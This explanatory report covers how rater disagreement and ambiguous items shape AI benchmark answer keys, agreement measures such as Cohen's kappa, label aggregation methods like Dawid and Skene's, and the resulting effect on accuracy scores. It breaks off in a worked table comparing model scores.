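# Grading AI systems when the correct answer depends on the reader's interpretation

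## What an answer key is and how an interpretation gets into it

An answer key lists the answers that count as correct when an AI system is tested. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or texts with an answer key, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. People supply the answers in many keys, and they sometimes interpret the same question differently. The key still usually gives only one answer per question, so a different answer counts as wrong even if it follows from another interpretation. Developers also train models on answers like these, so one group's interpretation can shape how later models behave.

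### One comment, ten raters

Suppose a company wants software that flags toxic comments. It has gathered several thousand comments from a discussion site, and one of them reads, in full, "You people are unbelievable." That comment is an item, a single thing to label. Ten raters (many papers call them annotators) each mark it "toxic" or "not toxic" using guidelines, the written instructions on what the labels mean. The guidelines might borrow the definition in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* by Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), under which language is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the discussion.

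Six raters choose "toxic" and four choose "not toxic". The company uses majority vote, the simplest way to merge several answers into one, and enters "toxic" in the key. That entry is the item's gold label, the one answer that counts as correct. Usage varies a little. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls a majority label "silver" and associates "gold" with experts, while *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) calls the majority's answer gold, as this report does.

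The key records only the label, not what the six took the comment to mean. "You people" could refer to an ethnic group, a political party or some friends who organised a surprise party. "Unbelievable" could express contempt or amazed thanks. Anyone who sees the comment on its own has to settle on a reading, perhaps without noticing, before they can apply the definition of toxicity.

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built an answer key by majority vote. At least ten crowdworkers judged each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and a comment counted as a personal attack if most of them said it was. *Ex Machina* notes that a comment everyone calls an attack is probably different in nature from one that 60% call an attack, but both get the same label. The researchers had also tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced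 the most agreement. That is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but the wording people agree on most may not be the closest to what a moderator means by harassment.

Guidelines can determine how a text is read before any rater labels it. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give an example from ACE, a project in which raters marked relations between the people and places in a text. Its 2002 guidelines told raters to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, if a sentence says Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", raters must mark her as being in the capital, although on one plain reading she has just left it. Aroyo and Welty object that such rules raise the agreement score by making raters choose labels they may not believe.

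### Where the label goes

The company can use its label in a benchmark, as the correct answer for scoring models. A model that answers "not toxic" then gets no credit for this item, although four of ten people would have said the same. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes the same effect in sexism detection with three raters per comment. A two-to-one label counts the same as a unanimous one, and a model that agrees with the outvoted rater is marked wrong.

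In training, the comment and its label form an example from which a model learns what to call toxic. Training and test examples often come from a single collection. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) used about 1.8 million comments from the platform Civil Comments, each with a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and labeled every comment at 0.5 or above "toxic". It then sampled half of the comments at random and split them 80 to 20 into training and test sets. Such splits are standard and show whether a model can handle comments it has not seen, but they cannot reveal a misreading that runs through the whole collection. If the raters consistently took a certain kind of joke for an insult, the model can learn to do the same and will score well for it.

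An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs, usually against a reference answer or a written criterion. If the criterion is "the reply must not be toxic", the judge's verdict depends on an interpretation of "toxic", just as a human rater's does. A reward model learns to score responses from human raters' comparisons between them, and developers use the scores to steer the training of a language model (a later section explains how). The scores reflect what the raters understood by "the better response".

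Models also write labels. For *ToxiREX*, a 2026 dataset by Schouten, Markov and Vossen, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the 125,000 comments in the training set, and native speakers labelled a test set of just under 3,000. In other projects, people check labels that a model has proposed, so the answer key starts from the model's reading. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describes a shift towards this arrangement. It warns of anchoring, because workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it.

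### Measuring agreement

Teams that collect labels usually judge their quality by how far the raters agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who both say "not toxic" nearly all the time will agree often even if neither reads the comments. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the two raters agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two raters label 100 comments:

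| | B says toxic | B says not toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A says toxic | 40 | 20 |
| A says not toxic | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 comments, so Po is 0.70. A says "toxic" 60% of the time and B 50%, so by chance both would say "toxic" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the comments and both "not toxic" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Pe is therefore 0.50, and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict.

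If toxic comments are rare, each rater might flag 10 comments out of 100, with 5 flagged by both. They then agree on 90 comments rather than 70, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Researchers often label ranges of kappa "moderate" or "substantial", though James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that the thresholds are not universally accepted and that scores from different measures are not always comparable.

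Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. Wulczyn and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.45 for their Wikipedia labels, in line with other crowdsourced work on toxic behaviour. For a single item, one can count the pairs of raters who agree. Ten raters make 45 pairs. The key would label "You people are unbelievable" as "toxic" without qualification, but only 21 pairs agree, 15 on "toxic" and 6 on "not toxic". Two raters picked at random from the ten would therefore give the same answer less than half the time.

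Raters can also agree on a wrong label. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects, borrow a distinction from measurement theory between reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity, which is whether it is correct. If all ten raters had read contempt into a comment that its author meant as thanks, they would have agreed perfectly on a wrong label.

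### Three causes of a six-to-four split

Suppose the company asks the four raters who answered "not toxic" why they did so. One pressed the wrong button. Two read the comment as delighted thanks. The fourth read it much as the majority did, as exasperated criticism of a group, but thinks a discussion site should tolerate comments that heated. All four answers count the same in the tally, but each of the three reasons calls for a different response from the company.

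Pressing the wrong button is a mistake, and the company should correct it, which changes the count to seven against three. Mistakes are common enough to justify routine checks. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time, though a rater who changes their mind about a hard item has not always made a mistake. Wulczyn and colleagues removed workers who scored below 70% on test questions, and discarded judgements where one worker had labelled the same comment both an attack and not an attack.

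The two raters who saw thanks made no mistake. They had an item with more than one reading, and telling them to be more careful would change nothing. Several readings can arise in different ways:

- In ambiguity, the item has distinct meanings that lead to different answers, as "unbelievable" does here.
- In vagueness, a criterion has no clear boundary. Two raters can both find a remark rude and still differ over whether it is rude enough to be toxic.
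- In underspecification, a request leaves out something one needs to know to satisfy it. "Summarise this report" does not say for whom, or how long the summary should be.

The remedy is to supply the missing information, either in the guidelines or alongside the item. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of each. In "Berlin decided ...", raters may mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation, and one more line in the guidelines would settle it. Whether a comment containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech can depend on who wrote it, so raters need information about the writer. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes the same distinction for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Clearer instructions can fix gaps in the guidelines, but ambiguity in the sentences is a separate source of disagreement. The two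 sources still interact, since *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) defines an ambiguous item relative to a set of guidelines, as a corner case that would leave even an expert unsure what to do.

In the invented case, the company can look up the thread. If the comment came in the middle of a quarrel, the raters who saw thanks would presumably switch to "toxic". If it was a reply to volunteers who had rebuilt a playground over a weekend, the raters who saw an insult would switch instead, and "toxic" was the wrong label. The six-to-four vote on the comment alone is compatible with either context. Sometimes there is no context to look up. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". If that is the whole text, the grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be the one that talks.

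Other raters understand the comment as the majority did but judge it differently. More context will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what people may say to one another. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) connects such differences to value pluralism, the view that they can reflect legitimate moral frameworks. The company has to decide whose judgement its software should follow. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply the organiser's policy whatever they think of it, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views. Descriptive labels can therefore depend on which raters are chosen. Goyal and colleagues gave the same comments to African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a group who identified as neither, and found that identity made a statistically significant difference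 to the labels. That difference may not come from values alone, because members of a group may also recognise meanings that outsiders miss.

In practice the causes overlap, and the labels alone seldom show which is responsible. Chew and colleagues try to separate them statistically. In the first version of their model, the label a rater gives an item on a given occasion is the item's true label plus error from three sources: the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. This version assumes one true label per item, so a rater who takes a justifiable second reading still counts as wrong. A second version allows the true label to differ from rater to rater, and Chew and colleagues offer a test of which version better suits a given task. The more direct method is to examine the disagreements one at a time. Schouten and colleagues did this with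 their test set and found that apparent disagreements often came from defensible alternative interpretations.

### From noise to variation

For a long time, researchers treated nearly all disagreement between raters as error, such as pressing the wrong button. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that later work still builds on. It assumes each item has one hidden true label, and it uses the votes to estimate both that label and each rater's error rates. It therefore treats a dissenting vote mostly as evidence about the rater rather than the item.

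In 2015, Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption that every item has one correct interpretation. They had asked people to name the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. For a sentence about gadolinium agents and a disease seen in patients who receive them, some people chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both answers look reasonable. Aroyo and Welty included the assumption in a list of seven "myths" of annotation, along with the belief that disagreement is bad. They argued that disagreement can indicate an unclear sentence, an unclear label or a careless worker.

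Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, applied the argument to benchmarks. Others had proposed cleaning disagreement out of the data, or testing models only on items where raters agree. Basile and colleagues replied that this might raise scores but would hide the nature of the task. Plank (2022) called such differences between raters "human label variation", preferring "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The term excludes errors such as attention slips. Plank also granted that a single truth makes sense where people agree closely, as with the question "Does this image contain a bird?" However, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite work on image labelling in which raters differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

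The programme that grew out of these papers is called perspectivism. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) distinguish a weak form, in which researchers collect many raters' labels but may still reduce them to one, from a strong form, in which they keep all the labels through training and testing. They extend the case for perspectivism beyond matters of taste, citing a radiology study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them.

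Noise is still a concern, because a team that keeps every label also keeps those from spammers and inattentive workers. Fleisig and colleagues list separating this noise from genuine disagreement among the programme's unsolved practical problems. They also repeat Plank's observation that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still score the resulting models against a majority-vote key.

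## Why careful readers give different answers to the same item

The six-to-four split over "You people are unbelievable" and the reasons behind it were invented. Real labels rarely come with reasons, so researchers have had to recover them, for instance by asking raters to justify a label and then check it a month later. The share of disagreement that comes from interpretation varies with the task, how the researchers picked the items, and what they count as a different reading.

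### Factual questions

Careful readers can give different answers even to questions of fact. NQ-open is a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia, and researchers had used it on the assumption that each question has one clear answer. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) report in *AmbigQA* that two people's answers to the test questions matched only 49.2% of the time on average. This figure somewhat understates agreement because it comes from comparing strings of text, so "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" count as a disagreement.

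To see how much of the rest was ambiguity, Min and colleagues re-examined 14,042 of the questions. They gave paid workers a question and a search box restricted to English Wikipedia, and asked for every plausible answer. A worker who found several also had to rewrite the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that each version had only one answer. Two workers did this separately for the development and test questions, which researchers set aside for tuning and scoring a model. If their answers didn't match exactly, a third worker checked and combined their lists.

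The workers found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Sixteen percent of the test questions had four or more. The share with more than one answer was 47% in the training portion, where one worker handled each question and nobody checked the work. People working alone presumably missed some answers, so the amount of ambiguity found depends partly on how thoroughly people look for it.

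One of the queries was "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened to the public on 16 November. Most people who ask probably want the later date, but the earlier one also correctly answers the question as typed. A grader using an answer key with only one date would mark the other wrong.

The wording of that question doesn't look ambiguous, and the two dates are a problem only for someone who has read the article. Min and colleagues trained a model to identify ambiguous questions from their wording alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common answer.

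They also sorted 100 of the development items by kind of ambiguity. An item could have several kinds, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| What the question leaves open | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which event | 39% | The season in which Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*: season 5 (informally) or season 7 (legally) |
| Which properties count | 27% | The number of episodes in a season of *Seven Deadly Sins*: 25, or 26 with a special episode |
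| Which person or thing | 23% | The number of career sacks by the American footballer Clay Matthews: 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.) or 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What type of answer | 16% | The singer of "What a Beautiful Name": the group Hillsong Live or its lead singer, Brooke Ligertwood |
| Which point in time | 13% | The release date of "the new" *Family Guy* season |
| Which of several questions | 3% | The "british pm and viceroy" during the Quit India movement, who were two people |

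Min and colleagues suspect that answer keys listing one answer per question make models look worse than they are. In a sample of 50 of their own model's predictions, 20 were for questions with a single answer, and the model got 13 of those (65%) right. The best systems of the time scored about 42% on NQ-open. However, 20 questions is a very small sample, and questions with one answer may be easier.

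### Ambiguity and variety

Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers to "Where is the Colosseum?", but hardly anyone would call the question ambiguous. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is right for the country and Atlanta for the US state, and no reading makes both right. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* that earlier work on detecting ambiguity failed to distinguish these two cases because it treated a variety of answers as a sign of ambiguity.

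Lee and colleagues propose a criterion of logical conflict, by which a question is ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation. Their raters asked whether two answers could appear in the same response without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. If so, the answers belonged to one interpretation. AmbigQA lists "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous, with a peak, a state and a country among the answers. Lee and colleagues count these as one place at different levels of detail. They also merge items that belong on one list, such as the filming locations of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, and different aspects of one thing, such as the band and the vocalist behind a song.

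Lee and colleagues took 2,000 AmbigQA questions, removed 321 whose answers change over time, and applied this criterion to the remaining 1,679. They moved 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous, and 15 the other way because the original workers had overlooked a competing reading. This left 414 ambiguous questions, down from about 605, so roughly a third of the questions originally labelled ambiguous were cases of variety. That fraction may not hold for all of AmbigQA, because they tried to balance the sample across their categories.

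The criterion also leaves room for judgement. The question about "What a Beautiful Name" in the table above would probably stop being ambiguous under the rule about aspects. Lee and colleagues keep "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" as ambiguous, because the family appeared in a short in 1987 and in prime time in 1989. The two Harry Potter dates look like a similar case, yet a reply that the film premiered on the 4th and opened on the 16th would mislead nobody. Two members of the team independently labelled 150 questions from all their sources and reached a high agreement of 88% (a kappa of 0.81), but they had devised the criterion themselves.

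Whether a question is ambiguous matters less for the harm an incomplete answer key does than for how to fix it. If the key lists only the state for the bristlecone pine, a model that names the peak will be marked wrong, whether or not the question is ambiguous. Adding the peak to the key fixes that. Adding Atlanta to the key for the capital of Georgia is less satisfactory, because a person who meant the country would then get a false answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

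### Inferences between sentences

In natural language inference, raters see two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Raters have nothing to look up, so their differences must come from how they interpret the words, what they assume about the situation, or carelessness.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, worked out what people's ratings should look like if they disagreed only through carelessness. If a pair of sentences has one right answer and people miss it by varying amounts, their ratings should cluster around a single value. If people read the pair in two ways, their ratings should form two clusters, and further ratings should fall into the same two.

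The researchers took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They fitted two statistical models to all but ten of each pair's ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, then checked which model better predicted the remaining ten.

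About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, which is perhaps less disagreement than the paper's title suggests. The extra curves generally predicted the unseen ratings at least as well as a single curve did. A single word often caused the second cluster. Raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and about whether to believe a statement because someone "confesses that" it is true.

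The company could look up the thread for the toxic comment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether more context helps in general. They swapped one word in sentences from Wikipedia and asked people to compare the two words alone, the two sentences, or the new sentence with the whole original paragraph. People disagreed more at each step, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. People who saw only the words mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". When people read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

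Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people with little context fall back on the same default reading. But longer texts are more tiring to rate, which could raise the variance without any new readings. Their measure of separate clusters nearly doubled when people saw a sentence instead of a word, then hardly changed when they saw the full paragraph. The paragraphs were just the surrounding text, and nobody had chosen them to settle the question, as the thread might settle it for the comment.

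Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 ratings per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. They selected 3,113 pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, for which only three of the five original raters had chosen the majority label. Another 1,532 items came from a related task. New raters had to pass a test on easy items, and the researchers mixed more easy items into the work and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them.

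Some of the disagreement disappeared with more ratings. For example, three of the five original raters said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of 100 new raters chose neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the selected SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. A three-to-two vote is therefore weak evidence of what most people think, and equally weak evidence that an item is ambiguous.

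Other splits remained in the new vote. One SNLI pair consists of "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" and "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." The original vote was three for entailment and two for neutral, and the new one was 50 to 50. Nie and colleagues did not collect reasons, but those who chose entailment may have thought that someone under a parachute is coming down safely, which is more or less what the second sentence says. Those who chose neutral may have thought that the person was gliding for fun and was never in danger.

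For 200 items from each dataset, Nie and colleagues then collected another 100 ratings per item from new participants. They compared the two groups' distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 for a guess that gave every label an equal share.

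Random slips would not produce such similar splits in two separate groups, but a misleading item might if it fools the same proportion of people each time. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult and make up about 16% of the two development sets they came from, so ChaosNLI is weak evidence of how often people disagree over ordinary pairs.

### Mistakes among the disagreements

One way to find mistakes is to have raters judge their own answers later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave 500 ChaosNLI pairs to four raters, at least three of them computational linguistics students. The raters could choose several labels for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each rater judged whether everyone's anonymized reasons, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still thought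 their own reason for it made sense.

The raters had produced 878 distinct labels for the 500 pairs. By this test, 129 of them, or 14.7%, were errors. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and left 749 labels, still an average of 1.5 per pair. When only the reasons accepted by at least two of the other three raters counted, 642 labels remained and alpha was 0.69. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing labels that few people support leaves less to disagree about.

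Some errors are plain. For a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia and the conversion of local people, one rater marked entailment, giving the reason that "the speaker does not understand". This has nothing to do with either sentence and perhaps belonged to another item. All four raters rejected the reason, including the one who wrote it.

Other cases are less clear. One text mentions a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second sentence claims that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5. A rater chose contradiction because the text gives cents, not dollars. That rater later withdrew the reason, which seems right because the text gives only the lowest price, but two of the other three raters accepted it. By then the rater had also read the others' reasons, and may have changed their mind rather than noticed a mistake. So 14.7% is an estimate of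 how many of their own labels raters would withdraw, which is not quite the same as how many were wrong.

There is evidence of much less real ambiguity in coreference, the task of deciding which earlier expression a word refers to. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues, 2026) cites a preliminary analysis that Poesio and colleagues published in 2019. Players of an online game had given about 20 judgements on each of some 108,000 expressions in English documents. Experts examined a sample and found genuine ambiguity in only about 9% of the expressions. They attributed the other disagreements to errors and to limitations of the coding scheme and the interface.

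Nedoluzhko and colleagues asked Czech speakers to explain their choices in the same kind of task. All three raters agreed on 49% of 1,024 passages, many of which the researchers had picked because they expected them to be difficult. One passage, from a review of a Renault, mentions "the vehicle itself". One rater took this to mean the model in general, while another took it to mean the particular car the magazine had tested, which had two sunroofs. Both explanations make sense, and a reader could finish the review without noticing that the phrase has two possible meanings.

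### Whether the text or the reader is the source

Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data to test their statistical framework, which separates the effects of the item, the rater and the occasion. When they first treated the consensus label as the truth, they found that how often labels differed from it varied much more across items than across raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). The odds of differing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, though this is partly circular, because they had identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Sentence length and shared vocabulary explained almost nothing.

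When the researchers then counted a label as wrong only if the rater later rejected it, the raters differed a great deal (1.19) and the items hardly at all (0.05). The same data can therefore seem to show that the texts are difficult or that the readers are idiosyncratic, depending on what counts as an error.

Chew and colleagues also analyzed which raters accepted whose reasons. Some raters were stricter than others, some items were harder, and some pairs of raters accepted each other's reasons more readily than one would expect from either rater alone. They conclude that stable individual readings describe this task better than a single shared truth. The evidence is fairly thin, because there were only four raters, items mattered nearly as much as strictness, and in four of the 16 pairings of rater and judge, people judged their own reasons. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people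 may also agree because they share a shortcut or a level of expertise.

Another way to test whether the text causes the disagreement is to compare human readers with language models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Each of the three labelled every text without discussing it, and 13 language models did the same tasks with the same written instructions. For each text, the researchers set aside one person's answer and called the text clear if the other two people agreed and ambiguous if they did not. They then compared the models' answers with the one they had set aside.

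In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched the person they were compared with on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that people disagreed about. Nedoluzhko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped passages by whether five automatic systems agreed. All three of their raters agreed in 66% of the passages where the systems gave the same answer, and in 39% of those where the systems differed.

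Random slips by the two people who determined whether a text was ambiguous cannot explain the fall from 89% to 66%. If one of them had pressed the wrong key, the third person and the models would still have tended to agree. Something about the text or the instructions must be involved. It could be a second reading, but a text that is merely hard would also cause everyone to make more errors.

Nakamura and colleagues also changed the instructions. In one task, on references to an adversary's domestic politics, the three people had reached an alpha of only about 0.27. New instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and advice on mixed cases raised it to 0.64. The people had an advantage, since they were relabelling texts under rules that they and their co-authors had written. But most of the recent models also came closer to the human answers, while two small ones,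 Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. Unclear rules had evidently caused much of the disagreement in that task. Even with the clearer rules, the three authors still disagreed on some texts.

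## How several answers are merged into one key, and what that does to scores

A team can get one answer per item by writing rules that tell raters which reading to take, or by letting raters answer as they see fit and merging the answers afterwards. Teams often do both, because raters rarely agree completely even under detailed rules.

### Telling raters which reading to take

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the rules given to annotators matter. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group answered a descriptive question, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered a prescriptive one, whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The second group had detailed guidelines to apply, while the third had only a short definition.

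| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance in the same spirit as Cohen's, but works for more than two raters.)

The short definition did not improve agreement. Raters who had it also disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their personal views, so they were probably giving personal views too. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets in language research have this problem, because their creators neither invite raters' own opinions nor rule them out. The resulting labels are neither a survey of opinion nor the application of a policy.

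Even detailed guidelines leave gaps that people fill with their own judgement. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak, and still had to do this. Someone also has to choose the reading that the guidelines impose, and may do so without consulting the people it affects. But written guidelines let others see that choice and object to it, whereas nobody writes down a reading that gets into the key through a vote.

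### Majority vote among a few raters

Suppose 60% of a site's users would call a certain comment toxic, and the company picks five users at random to label it. The key will say "not toxic" if none, one or two of the five say "toxic". The probability of that is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317

so the key contradicts most users about 32% of the time. If the company repeated the exercise with five new people, the two labels would differ 43% of the time (2 × 0.317 × 0.683). For a comment that 90% of users would call toxic, five raters return "not toxic" less than 1% of the time. The luck of the draw matters mainly where opinion is divided.

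Adding raters improves the key slowly. With 11 raters, the key still contradicts most users about 25% of the time, and reducing this to 2% takes 101 raters. Few projects can pay for that many. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but only for 15 examples.

Even a very large panel solves only the sampling problem. The key would almost always be "toxic", which is what most users think, but 40% of users would still disagree with it.

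### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

Majority vote gives a careless worker as much say as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their application was patient records. For labels, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Give every item a provisional label, for instance by majority vote.
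2. For each rater, work out how often they gave each answer to items with each provisional label. These are the rater's estimated error rates. Also work out how common each label is.
3. For each item, take each possible label in turn. Multiply how common that label is by the probability, given their error rates, that these raters would have answered as they did if it were the true one. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
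4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's procedure works well when raters really are unreliable. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) simulated raters labelling the outputs of several AI systems, so that the true labels were known. When 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, the mean squared error in the systems' scores was 0.0084 with majority vote and 0.0035 with Dawid and Skene's procedure.

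Merging answers into one key works less well when raters disagree because they interpret the items differently. Suppose five raters, A to E, label 100 comments and never make mistakes. On any reading, 40 comments are toxic and another 40 are harmless. The other 20 are like "You people are unbelievable", which is toxic if read as contempt but harmless if read as thanks. A, B and C always read these comments as contempt, while D and E always read them as thanks.

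Majority vote labels 60 comments toxic. Measured against those labels, A, B and C are perfect, while D and E have missed 20 of the 60 toxic comments. In step 3, one of the 20 disputed comments gets the following weights:

- Toxic: 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.067
- Not toxic: 0.4 × 0 × 0 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0

The second weight is zero because, by the procedure's estimates, A, B and C have never called a harmless comment toxic. The estimated probability that the comment is toxic is therefore 100%. The next round changes nothing, so the procedure stops. It has turned a three-to-two split into a certainty, and it gives D and E an error rate of 20%, although neither made a mistake.

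The low rating then affects other labels. Suppose everyone also presses the wrong button on one comment in 20. The accuracy estimates should settle near 95% for A, B and C, and for D and E near 95% on harmless comments and 65% on toxic ones. If A, D and E call a comment harmless and B and C call it toxic, majority vote labels it harmless. The procedure gives "toxic" a weight of 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95² × 0.35² = 0.0033 and "not toxic" a weight of 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.05² × 0.95² = 0.0009, so it labels the comment toxic, with a probability of 79%.

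If the company had happened to hire three people who heard thanks and two who heard contempt, the method would have rated the latter two as unreliable, because it assumes that each item has one hidden true label. Xu and Jurgens describe a newer method, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate label for each demographic group. That would help D and E only if the two readings matched the demographic groups.

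### Asking an expert or dropping the item

Some teams send disputed items to an expert to decide, a practice called adjudication. This makes most sense when there is a detailed policy, because the expert can then check whether a rater misapplied it or whether it has a gap. Without a policy, the expert mostly adds another reading, which prevails because of the expert's status. Experts also disagree among themselves. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of a popular Reddit forum in which moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Basile and colleagues say that adjudication needs serious reconsideration, as do the usual ways of measuring agreement and evaluating models.

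Other teams drop the disputed items, which avoids doubtful labels but can remove many of the cases the test is meant to cover. In one collection of about 24,000 tweets that Gordon and colleagues cite, a majority of raters labeled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but the raters were unanimous about only 1.3%. A key restricted to unanimous labels would lose roughly three quarters of the tweets that the majority considered hate speech.

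Dropping disputed comments would also skew the sexism dataset of Bazaid and Zubiaga, which contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment, and they split two to one on 34.1% of them. Removing those would cut 43% of the comments with the majority label "sexist", but only 28% of the rest. Moderators would still have to deal with such comments. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) reject dropping disputed items for a similar reason in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. Many people regard the labelling of harmful content as inherently subjective, and systems have to be tested on it anyway.

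### What one reading per item does to accuracy

A little algebra shows how a key with one reading per item affects scores. Let

- *a* be the share of items that have two readings with different answers,
- *p* the probability that the key takes the commoner reading of such an item,
- *q* the probability that the model takes the commoner reading, and
- *k* the model's accuracy once the reading is fixed.

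On items with one reading, the model gets credit with probability *k*. On an ambiguous item, it first has to take the same reading as the key. Both take the commoner one with probability *pq*, and both take the other with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The model then still has to answer correctly. If all of these are independent,

score = *k*[(1 − *a*) + *a*(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))]

Suppose a fifth of the items are ambiguous and the key uses the more common reading for 70% of them. Five raters deciding by majority vote would produce about that percentage if each chose the more common reading with a probability of 60%.

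| System | *k* | *q* | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger model, either reading equally often | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.855 |
| Weaker model, always the commoner reading | 0.92 | 1 | 0.865 |
| Stronger model, always the commoner reading | 0.95 | 1 | 0.893 |
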